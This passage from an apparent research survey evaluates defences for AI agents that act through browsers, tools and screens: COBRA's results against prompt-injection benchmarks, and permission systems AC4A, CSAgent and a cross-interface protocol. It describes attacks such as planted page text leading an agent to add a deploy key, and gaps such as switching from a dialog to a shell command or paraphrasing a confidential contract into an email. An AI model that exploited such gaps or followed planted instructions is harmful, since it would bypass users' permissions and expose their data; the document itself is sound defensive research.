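| An action outside the plan | 9 | 67% | 89% | 89% |
| A permission from an earlier branch | 10 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| A choice inside four nested branches | 5 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| All cases | 199 | 87.6% | 89.5% | 94.4% |

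The 72 cases that move an operation between HTTP and MCP matter most for hybrid agents, because they test whether an agent can do on one route what the plan forbids on the other. When the two proxies stopped sharing their constraints, all 72 attacks succeeded, even though the separate checks on tools and on the browser were still running.

The earlier system is designed so that outside text can't add an action to its plan, yet attacks that tried to do this succeeded in 89 percent of the cases the system could run. The scoring may explain this, because a harmful click within a planned step could count as a successful attack.

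The comparison is also somewhat unfair to dual-model designs in general. The original CaMeL included rules about where data may go, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because such rules are hard to write for clicks.

COBRA's score of zero needs some caution, partly because the same group designed the attacks and the defence. Four of the five authors had also worked on the earlier dual-model system. An attack counts as successful if the harmful action breaks the constraints in force at that point. The score therefore measures how well COBRA enforces its constraints, but a harmful action that the constraints mistakenly allowed might not count.

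The threat model also assumes weaker attackers, who know how COBRA works but can't adapt to the particular plan. Foerster and colleagues had assumed that attackers could roughly predict it, which seems realistic because planners often solve similar tasks in similar ways.

COBRA blocked legitimate actions in four of the 138 runs without an attack, all four in tests of changing or nested branches. It kept 97 percent of the earlier system's success on ordinary tasks.

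### Tests by other researchers

Zingrillo and colleagues also ran COBRA on four benchmarks that other groups had designed.

| Benchmark | Attacks | Within COBRA's scope | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Harm | 51 | 21 | 30, which use mail and other channels |
| WASP | 21 | 19 | 2, which depend on the meaning of a text |
| MCPTox | 1,223 | 1,210 | 13, which the server carries out unseen |
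| MCPSecBench | 17 | 9 | 8, such as attacks on the transport |
| Total | 1,312 | 1,259 | 53 |

COBRA blocked all 1,259 attacks within its scope, although it needed site descriptions to block those from WASP. MCPTox supplied 96 percent of the attacks, so the result mainly shows how COBRA handles poisoned tool descriptions. COBRA and the earlier dual-model system both stopped all 51 OS-Harm attacks, including the 30 that never pass through a proxy, because the planner never read the planted instructions.

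*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative of the four for work in a browser. It uses self-hosted copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum. The attacker can only write ordinary posts, issues and comments, and can't add pop-ups or change the page's layout. The attacker's 21 goals include deleting a project, adding the attacker as an owner and changing the user's email address.

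The agents that Evtimov and colleagues tested often began to follow the attacker's planted instructions but seldom completed the attack. An agent using OpenAI's o1 began to follow them in 85.7 percent of cases and achieved the attacker's goal in 16.7 percent. The researchers call this "security by incompetence". The models date from 2025 or earlier, and a more capable agent might complete more of the attacks.

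Of the 19 WASP attacks within COBRA's scope, five send a request to another site, and COBRA blocked these by limiting the agent to permitted sites. The other 14 misuse the site the user is already working on, and all 14 succeeded when COBRA had no site description. In one of these, the user asks for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the planted text leads the agent to add a deploy key, which gives outside software access to the project. Because both requests go to the same site, COBRA needs a site description to distinguish them. With site descriptions, it blocked all 14 attacks and still allowed the legitimate tasks.

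In MCPTox, 1,210 of the attacks change which tool the agent calls or the arguments it sends, and COBRA compares both with the plan. In the remaining 13, the call is identical to the legitimate one, but a malicious server does something other than what was requested, which no proxy in front of the server can detect.

Under attack, agents on MCPTox completed 79 percent of their legitimate tasks, compared with 100 percent when the constraints weren't enforced. Zingrillo and colleagues attribute most of the loss to poor plans rather than to the proxy blocking legitimate calls.

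### What planning in advance costs

A planner that can't see the screen can't react to surprises. Zingrillo and colleagues measured the effect on the 361 tasks of OSWorld-MCP, with up to five attempts per task. The second column of the table gives the score of the screen model working alone as an ordinary agent.

| Planner and screen model | Screen model alone | With COBRA | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
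| GPT-5 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 23.5% | 36.8% | +13.3 |
| GPT-5 and OpenCUA-7B | 23.8% | 32.4% | +8.6 |
| GPT-5 and OpenCUA-32B | 30.7% | 33.2% | +2.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 in both roles | 42.1% | 25.5% | −16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in both roles | 51.0% | 38.8% | −12.2 |

The gains in the top rows come from adding GPT-5, a much stronger model, to a small one, so they don't show that the restrictions help. The rows with one model in both roles give a better idea of how much the restrictions reduce performance. In those rows, Sonnet 5 failed almost a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

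The loss depends on the type of work. Sonnet 5's success rate fell from 74 to 30 percent on spreadsheet tasks and from 37 to 17 percent on tasks that use several applications, but it rose from 61 to 78 percent in the code editor VS Code. Spreadsheet tasks often depend on the sheet's contents, which the planner can't see.

Allowing five attempts also makes the results look better than they would in real use. A benchmark can check each attempt and restart from a clean desktop, but a failed attempt on a real computer may leave half-finished changes behind. With GPT-5 and UI-TARS, COBRA completed 78 tasks, or 21.6 percent, on the first attempt.

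To improve on this, the researchers had the planner write five plans with different strategies and merge them into one program. First-attempt successes rose to 105, while the average cost per task rose from $0.33 to $0.59.

COBRA also outperformed the earlier dual-model system on 86 tasks that both attempted, completing 36 against 22. But COBRA had MCP tools and five attempts, and the 22 successes match results that Foerster and colleagues reported for three attempts, so the difference doesn't show how much COBRA's design helped.

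None of the websites in the OSWorld-MCP tests had an approved site description, so COBRA ran with the looser limits. All 14 same-site attacks in WASP had succeeded under those limits. The completion rates don't show how much an agent could do on these sites under the stricter limits.

### Where COBRA has nothing to inspect

COBRA's proxies can inspect only HTTP requests and MCP calls. They miss messages that an email program sends through SMTP, the standard protocol for outgoing mail, and local files that a desktop application changes or deletes without contacting a server. The plan still prevents outside text from adding a step such as "send an email". But if the plan already includes that step, the proxies can't check the recipient of a message sent through SMTP.

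Some web traffic is also hard to inspect. Many sites use WebSockets, connections that stay open for live updates, and often send the data in their own formats. Meng and colleagues left this traffic for future work. COBRA also can't assess the content of free text, so it can't distinguish a polite comment from an abusive one if both go to the same address.

For ordinary websites, the main obstacle is obtaining site descriptions. Zingrillo and colleagues built MESA, a tool that explores a site and drafts a description. Its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 web tasks from OSWorld-MCP and 18 of 26 tasks on a Reddit-like site. Someone still has to correct each draft and update it when the site changes.

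A site's owner is best placed to maintain its description but may not want to, especially if the site earns money from advertisements, which agents ignore. Meng and colleagues expect owners to publish descriptions to protect their users, and think this is more likely than the web quickly adopting MCP. Until owners do, a user who wants COBRA's stricter limits has to maintain the descriptions herself or trust someone else's.

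## Keeping one permission valid across tools, browser and screen

COBRA applies the same constraints to an agent's MCP calls and its web requests, but its planner writes them for a single task. Users and companies also want permissions that last longer, such as "the agent may read my calendar for June". If the host checks that permission only when the agent calls the calendar's tools, the agent can still read July's entries on the calendar's web page.

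In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) report a gap of this kind in ChatGPT, one of five commercial agents they tried in May and June 2026. Its chat mode asked the user to approve every action that fell under a permission. In agent mode, where the model controls a remote browser, they found no way to set permissions, and the agent opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI may have changed this since.

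In Claude Code, rules for reading and editing files govern the built-in file tools, while the sandbox's file settings govern shell commands and don't apply to the built-in reading tool, according to a University of Vermont support page. An administrator who wants to keep Claude out of a folder should therefore set both. Users can also write rules about particular shell commands, but these rules only match the command's text. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program" and recommends the sandbox for limits that must hold however the model words the command.

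Even when both routes have a check, the same permission can allow different things on each. Suppose a form for sharing a document grants read access by default, while the matching shell command grants write access. An approval to "share this document" is then harmless if the agent uses the form but risky if it uses the command.

An agent that can act through several routes therefore needs complete mediation, meaning that every action is checked, on all of them, and the checks must reach the same decision whichever route it takes. Researchers have tried attaching the permission to the data, the user's purpose, and the effect of the action.

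### One permission for a calendar's API and its web page

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to data. Each permission pairs a resource with an action, such as reading or creating. Resources form a tree, like folders on a computer. In a calendar, years contain months and months contain days, so permission to read June 2026 also covers 29 June.

When the agent tries to access something, AC4A works out which permissions the access requires and subtracts the ones the user has granted. It allows the access only if nothing is left over. If the agent requests June and July but has permission only for June, July is left over and AC4A blocks the whole request. The user can see the missing permissions on a dashboard and decide whether to grant them.

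AC4A finds out what an access requires in a different way on each route:

- For a call to the calendar's API, the application's developer supplies a function that turns the operation's name and arguments into a permission. A request for the events from 1 to 30 June becomes "June 2026, read".
- For the web page, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. AC4A reads the displayed month from the page and puts a dark box over any linked part that the agent has no permission to use. It repeats this whenever the page or the permissions change.

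In one demonstration, a user asks her agent to find free time in June 2026. She hasn't granted any permissions yet, so the API call fails and the browser agent sees Outlook Calendar covered up. She then grants permission to read her calendar for June.

| Request | Permission required | API agent | Browser agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find free time in June | June 2026, read | Receives the events | Can see the calendar |
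| Find free time in July | July 2026, read | Receives an error | Finds the calendar covered |
| Add an event on 29 June | 29 June 2026, create | Receives an error | Finds the controls for new events covered |

The two routes give matching results here, but they may not always do so. In Sharma and Grossman's published configuration for Outlook, the "New event" button requires create permission for every year, and "Save" requires write permission for the date on the form. If the user grants create permission for 29 June alone, the API agent should be able to add the event, while the browser agent should still find the "New event" button covered. That error is on the safe side, but it shows that the two routes need matching descriptions of what each access requires, as well as a shared list of permissions.

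AC4A has no conditions on amounts yet. To let an agent approve invoices only up to 2,000 euros, a developer would have to define "approve up to 2,000 euros" as a separate resource. Permissions also last until the user removes them. If she grants write permission for one day in her calendar so that the agent can move an appointment, the agent could later delete another appointment on that day. Sharma and Grossman suggest permissions that expire after one use, but leave open who should decide when a permission expires this way.

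The evidence for AC4A consists of two demonstrations, a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that involves Outlook, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves. They report no attack success rate and don't measure how often AC4A interrupts legitimate work.

### Rules that depend on the user's purpose

Permission to delete a file is reasonable for some purposes and not for others. In CSAgent, Gong and colleagues therefore index the rules by both the function and the user's intent. Their example for deleting files includes these rules:

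| User's purpose | Conditions for deleting a file |
|---|---|
| Clear out temporary files | The file is in a temporary folder and is old enough |
| Remove a particular file | The user named the file, and the system doesn't depend on it |
| Tidy up duplicates | The file is a confirmed duplicate, and a recent backup exists |

When the user sends a request, a language model selects the purposes that fit it. Before each action, ordinary code looks up the rules for the function involved and the selected purpose, and checks them against current values, such as the file's location. Harmless functions need no check, while the most dangerous ones, such as resetting the system, always require the user's confirmation. Text on a web page can't change the rules or the user's request, so a planted instruction works only if the action it calls for satisfies the rules.

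The language model may select the wrong purpose. Gong and colleagues say that it chooses from a fixed list and that a wrong choice usually makes the check fail, which blocks the action. They don't report how often the model chooses wrongly.

They tested each route on its own benchmark:

| Route | Benchmark | Attack success rate | Added running time | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | AgentBench | 0.11% | Under 5% | 200% |
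| Tool calls | AgentDojo | 1.97% | 48% | 34% |
| Screen | AndroidWorld | 1.21% | Under 5% | 7% |

The overall figure of 99.36 percent of attacks blocked comes from the geometric mean of the three attack success rates, which gives less weight to the worst result than a simple average does. A simple average would put the attack success rate at 1.10 percent instead of 0.64 percent. The choice of average matters more for running time, where the overall figure is 6.83 percent but a simple average would exceed 16 percent.

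The attacks also differ. AgentDojo plants instructions in what the agent reads. For the other two benchmarks, Gong and colleagues paired user requests with actions that didn't match them and tested whether CSAgent blocked the actions. Those tests measure the quality of the rules, but they don't include an attacker trying to mislead an agent.

On AgentDojo, CSAgent prevented every attack except some in the travel tasks, where 7.86 percent succeeded. Gong and colleagues consider those attacks content safety problems outside CSAgent's scope. CSAgent also reduced the share of legitimate tasks the agent completed under attack, from 54 to 35 percent overall and from 65 to 18 percent in the tasks set in the workplace chat program Slack. Many of these tasks depend on information from email or the web, which CSAgent treats as untrusted. Gong and colleagues say a real user could approve a blocked action,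 whereas their test ended the task at that point.

None of the tests gave an agent two routes to the same function. CSAgent treats a tool for creating calendar events and a button that does the same as separate functions, each with its own rules, and Gong and colleagues describe no step that makes the two sets agree. Their measurements suggest that such a step may be necessary. When a language model wrote rules for the same function several times, the versions had an average similarity of only 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. They therefore argue for writing the rules once, before the agent runs. But a model that drafts one set from a tool's documentation and another from a button's code could still produce different limits for the same operation.

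### An approval that works on one route only

*Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) ties permission to an action's effect. In its example, an agent has permission to grant read access to one code repository. The graphical dialog for sharing the repository checks permissions, but a shell command reaches the same access list through unregistered code, so the agent can skip the check.

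Suppose that the repository is called `billing-tools` and the new reader is Lena (both names are made up). Zhu and Wang's protocol would work like this:

1. **Inventory.** The company lists every route to the access list: the dialog, the shell command, the API, any scripts and the MCP tool. For each one, it records where a request enters, where it meets the check and where the change becomes permanent.
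2. **Translation.** The agent fills in the dialog. Software turns the request into a common description with ten fields, including who is acting, the operation, the repository, the recipient and the level of access. The description has to spell out defaults. If the dialog grants write access unless told otherwise, the description contains "write", and the request exceeds the permission.
3. **Approval.** The software compares the description with the agent's permission and with everything the agent has already done. It then records the repository's current state and issues a ticket for this request on this route.
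4. **Commit.** Just before the change, the software translates the request again and compares it with the ticket. If someone has meanwhile given the name `billing-tools` to a different repository, or the permission has expired, it refuses.
5. **Receipt.** The access service uses up the ticket, makes the change and returns a receipt. Without a valid receipt, the software reports the outcome as unknown.

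All tickets for one request share a single-use key, so an agent that retries without knowing whether its first attempt worked can't make the same change twice, even through another route. If an agent approved an invoice and then lost its MCP connection, an accounting service with this protection would refuse a second approval of that invoice.

Suppose the dialog freezes after the third step and the agent switches to the shell command. If the command has the same effect, the policy decision should be the same. Otherwise an agent could get around a refusal by switching interfaces.

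The dialog's ticket is not valid for the command, because it records a check of the dialog's fields, defaults and destination, and nobody has yet checked the command's. If the agent presents that ticket with the command, the software cancels the ticket, changes nothing and makes the agent start again from the translation step. The permission is still valid, so the software can issue a new ticket without asking the user again. The log then contains both the attempted switch and the new approval.

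A new ticket is reliable only if the translation for the new route is correct. If the command's translator leaves out the level of access, the second check repeats the mistake. Correct translation is one of the nine assumptions in Zhu and Wang's proofs.

### A permitted read followed by a permitted message

An agent may have permission to read a confidential contract and to email a supplier. These permissions are risky together, like the pairs of tools in the calendar and Git cases, because the agent could read the contract on the screen and email its contents to the supplier with a tool.

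In Zhu and Wang's protocol, reading the contract produces a handle labeled "confidential". When the agent prepares the email, the software checks which handles the message draws on. If one is confidential and the recipient is outside the company, the software adds a third effect, disclosure of data, to the list of things the agent is about to do. The agent can send the email only if its permission covers both the message and the disclosure. The label stays with the handle when the agent changes routes, and the software searches the agent's whole history, so splitting the job between two routes doesn't avoid the check.

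The permission has a single yes-or-no setting for such disclosures. With that setting alone, a user can't allow the contract to go only to her lawyer, although the permission for the message does name the recipient.

More seriously, the rule works only if the message refers to the handle. A language model that has read the contract can instead paraphrase its terms in an email. Zhu and Wang state that their rule doesn't cover screenshots, the clipboard, shared files or encoded text, and that these need their own tracking or a more general way to track information. The rule is therefore least useful for screen control, where confidential text is hardest to track.

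### Tests on a reference model

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on a model with 12 kinds of effect, such as deleting a document or granting access. Each effect has five routes (graphical interface, command line, API, script and MCP), for a total of 60. They generated 1,732 scenarios and ran each through two versions of the software, one that passes requests directly and one that queues them. This produced 3,464 traces, or records of what happened.

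| Scenario | Traces | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted effect | 960 | Carried out |
| Forbidden effect | 960 | Refused |
| Forbidden effect tried through another route | 768 | Refused |
| Ticket presented on the wrong route | 192 | Carried out only after a new approval |
| Change of state between approval and commit | 192 | Refused |
| Unregistered interface | 192 | Refused |
| Confidential read followed by an external message | 200 | Read allowed, message refused |

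Every outcome matched what Zhu and Wang had specified. A separate program, which shares no code with the part that makes the decisions, checked and accepted all the traces. Zhu and Wang wrote both programs, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.

They also ran mutation tests, in which they introduced one fault at a time to see whether the software would notice:

- It rejected all 24 faulty inventories, including five with a path around the check.
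- It rejected all 720 faulty translations, such as a request with one of the ten fields missing.
- The checking program rejected all 26 falsified sets of records.
- In 168 tests of the commit step, such as an expired permission or a lost receipt, the software always gave the specified result.

Zhu and Wang then worked out what simpler designs would miss. A design that applies one policy to all routes, but doesn't tie approvals to the route, the current state and the agent's history, would handle 1,440 of the 1,732 scenarios correctly. It would miss all the route switches, state changes and combined disclosures. Checking only the graphical interface would handle 576 correctly. These totals depend on how many scenarios of each kind they generated, so they don't predict how many real attacks each design would stop.

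The tests used invented documents, messages and accounts. No language model chose any actions, and Zhu and Wang didn't install the protocol in a product. The requests also arrived with all ten fields filled in, so the software never had to interpret a free-form command or a click. Zhu and Wang also tested adapters they wrote for requests in the format of two existing agent systems, WeaveBench and Microsoft's Magentic-UI. The adapters handled all 63 requests correctly, but the researchers didn't run either system. They have kept their code and traces private, so others can't yet repeat the work.

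This evidence supports the claim that the rules are consistent and the software follows them. No one has yet measured how often the protocol would stop an attack on a working agent or interfere with its ordinary tasks.

### Whether anyone can list every route

A permission holds on all routes only if the system knows about them or refuses the ones it doesn't know.

| System | Action missing from its rules | Result |
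|---|---|---|
| AC4A | API call | The developer decides, and Sharma and Grossman suggest requiring broad permissions |
| AC4A | Element of a web page | The agent can see and use it |
| CSAgent | Function or purpose | CSAgent asks the user or tells the agent to plan again |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Request that reaches the check | The software refuses it |
| Zhu and Wang's protocol | Request on a route that avoids the check | Nothing stops it |

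AC4A leaves unlisted page elements open because most of them, such as headings and logos, contain nothing to protect. But this also leaves open any sensitive element that a website adds later. If the calendar's owner adds an "Export" button, for example, the agent can use it without permission until someone updates the configuration. AC4A also covers only APIs and web pages, so it cannot restrict what an agent does in desktop programs.

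CSAgent looks for functions in an application's source code. In tests on Android apps, it found nearly twice as many screen elements as AutoDroid, which explores apps by operating them, and about four times as many as UI-CTX, which analyses their code. The comparison doesn't show how many elements all three tools missed, but asking the user about unknown functions reduces the danger from missed elements.

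Zhu and Wang inventory the routes a request can take by starting where changes become permanent and working backwards to every point where a request can enter. Their software then removes the check from the inventory and rejects the inventory if any request could still get through. The researchers acknowledge that their guarantee assumes the inventory matches the real system, so the test misses any route left out of it. They also note that a scan of the source code can miss routes that a program adds while it runs.

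An unrestricted shell makes a complete inventory impossible in practice, because a single command can start almost any other program. Zhu and Wang advise companies to offer the agent a fixed set of shell operations or to leave the shell out of the inventory. If the agent can still use a shell that was left out, the protocol's guarantees don't cover what it does there.

### What each system knows about a click

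CSAgent addresses this problem most directly. When the agent proposes a click at (912, 644), CSAgent looks up the element at that position, reads its identifier and finds the function the developer has connected to it. It therefore treats a click on "Approve" in an accounting app as approving an invoice. Cowork's permission for an application, by contrast, covers every button in it.

CSAgent's lookup requires the app's source code. Gong and colleagues tested it only on open-source Android apps and acknowledge that this requirement may limit adoption. They think CSAgent could also work on websites, but expect it to be less effective there because websites vary more.

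AC4A covers forbidden buttons before the agent sees the page, so it doesn't have to interpret clicks. Whoever writes the configuration labels what each button does, and AC4A can't verify those labels. It assumes that the user trusts the application and that the configuration is correct. Unlike COBRA's proxies, it doesn't inspect the request that the page sends after a click, so it can't catch a mislabelled button at that stage.

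Zhu and Wang's software receives a graphical action as a registered form with its fields filled in, rather than as coordinates, so the translators must already have established what the click means. CSAgent's lookup could supply part of that information. Zhu and Wang compare their protocol with CSAgent but don't test the two together.

### Who writes and maintains the rules

Sharma and Grossman say AC4A's most significant practical limitation is the upkeep of its mapping files. Developers know their own APIs best, but anyone can write these files for a website, as the researchers did for Outlook without Microsoft's help. The files can stop working when the website's owner changes the page, and a mistake in one may either block legitimate work or expose private data.

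Users of AC4A can pick permissions from the resource tree or describe them in ordinary language and review a model's draft. An optional mode called YOLO lets a model grant whatever the agent needs without asking the user, which Sharma and Grossman say isn't secure. Of the 21 research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey, AC4A is one of six that clearly let users change or withdraw permissions later. But users have to watch for overlaps, because withdrawing a permission for all of 2026 leaves October 2026 open if they also granted that month separately.

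Michael and Roesner also rate AC4A as one of the two systems that come closest to combining low effort for users, formally defined rules and predictable enforcement. But they object that it has no concrete formal definition and that it relies on functions from outside developers, who could use a language model inside them. AC4A permits this, though its published examples use ordinary code. Michael and Roesner work at the same university as AC4A's creators and thank Grossman for his comments, so their favourable rating isn't fully independent.

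In CSAgent, a language model drafts the policies and the application's developers review them. The Android apps had about 150 policies each on average. Gaps in the first drafts let some attacks on the command line and the screen succeed. After one round of corrections, CSAgent blocked all of those attacks. But the corrections were based on failures in the same tests, so this result doesn't show how the new policies would handle other attacks.

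CSAgent also collects reports from users' devices when its rules block something the user wants or allow something they don't, and suggests rule changes to the developers. Everyone receives the same rules, so one correction reaches all users. Michael and Roesner object that users cannot prevent or reverse such updates. CSAgent lets users opt out of sending reports, but not out of the resulting rules.

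Zhu and Wang's protocol requires the most cooperation. A company has to review its inventory whenever a button's code, a command, an API address or an MCP tool changes, and each new version cancels all outstanding tickets. The service that makes the final change must also check the ticket at that moment and return a receipt. A company could build this into its own accounting system, though Zhu and Wang don't estimate the work. It can't add the same check to Outlook or a supplier's website unless the owner agrees. AC4A's page configurations don't need the owner's agreement, so they are easier to adopt for other companies' websites, but they give weaker protection.
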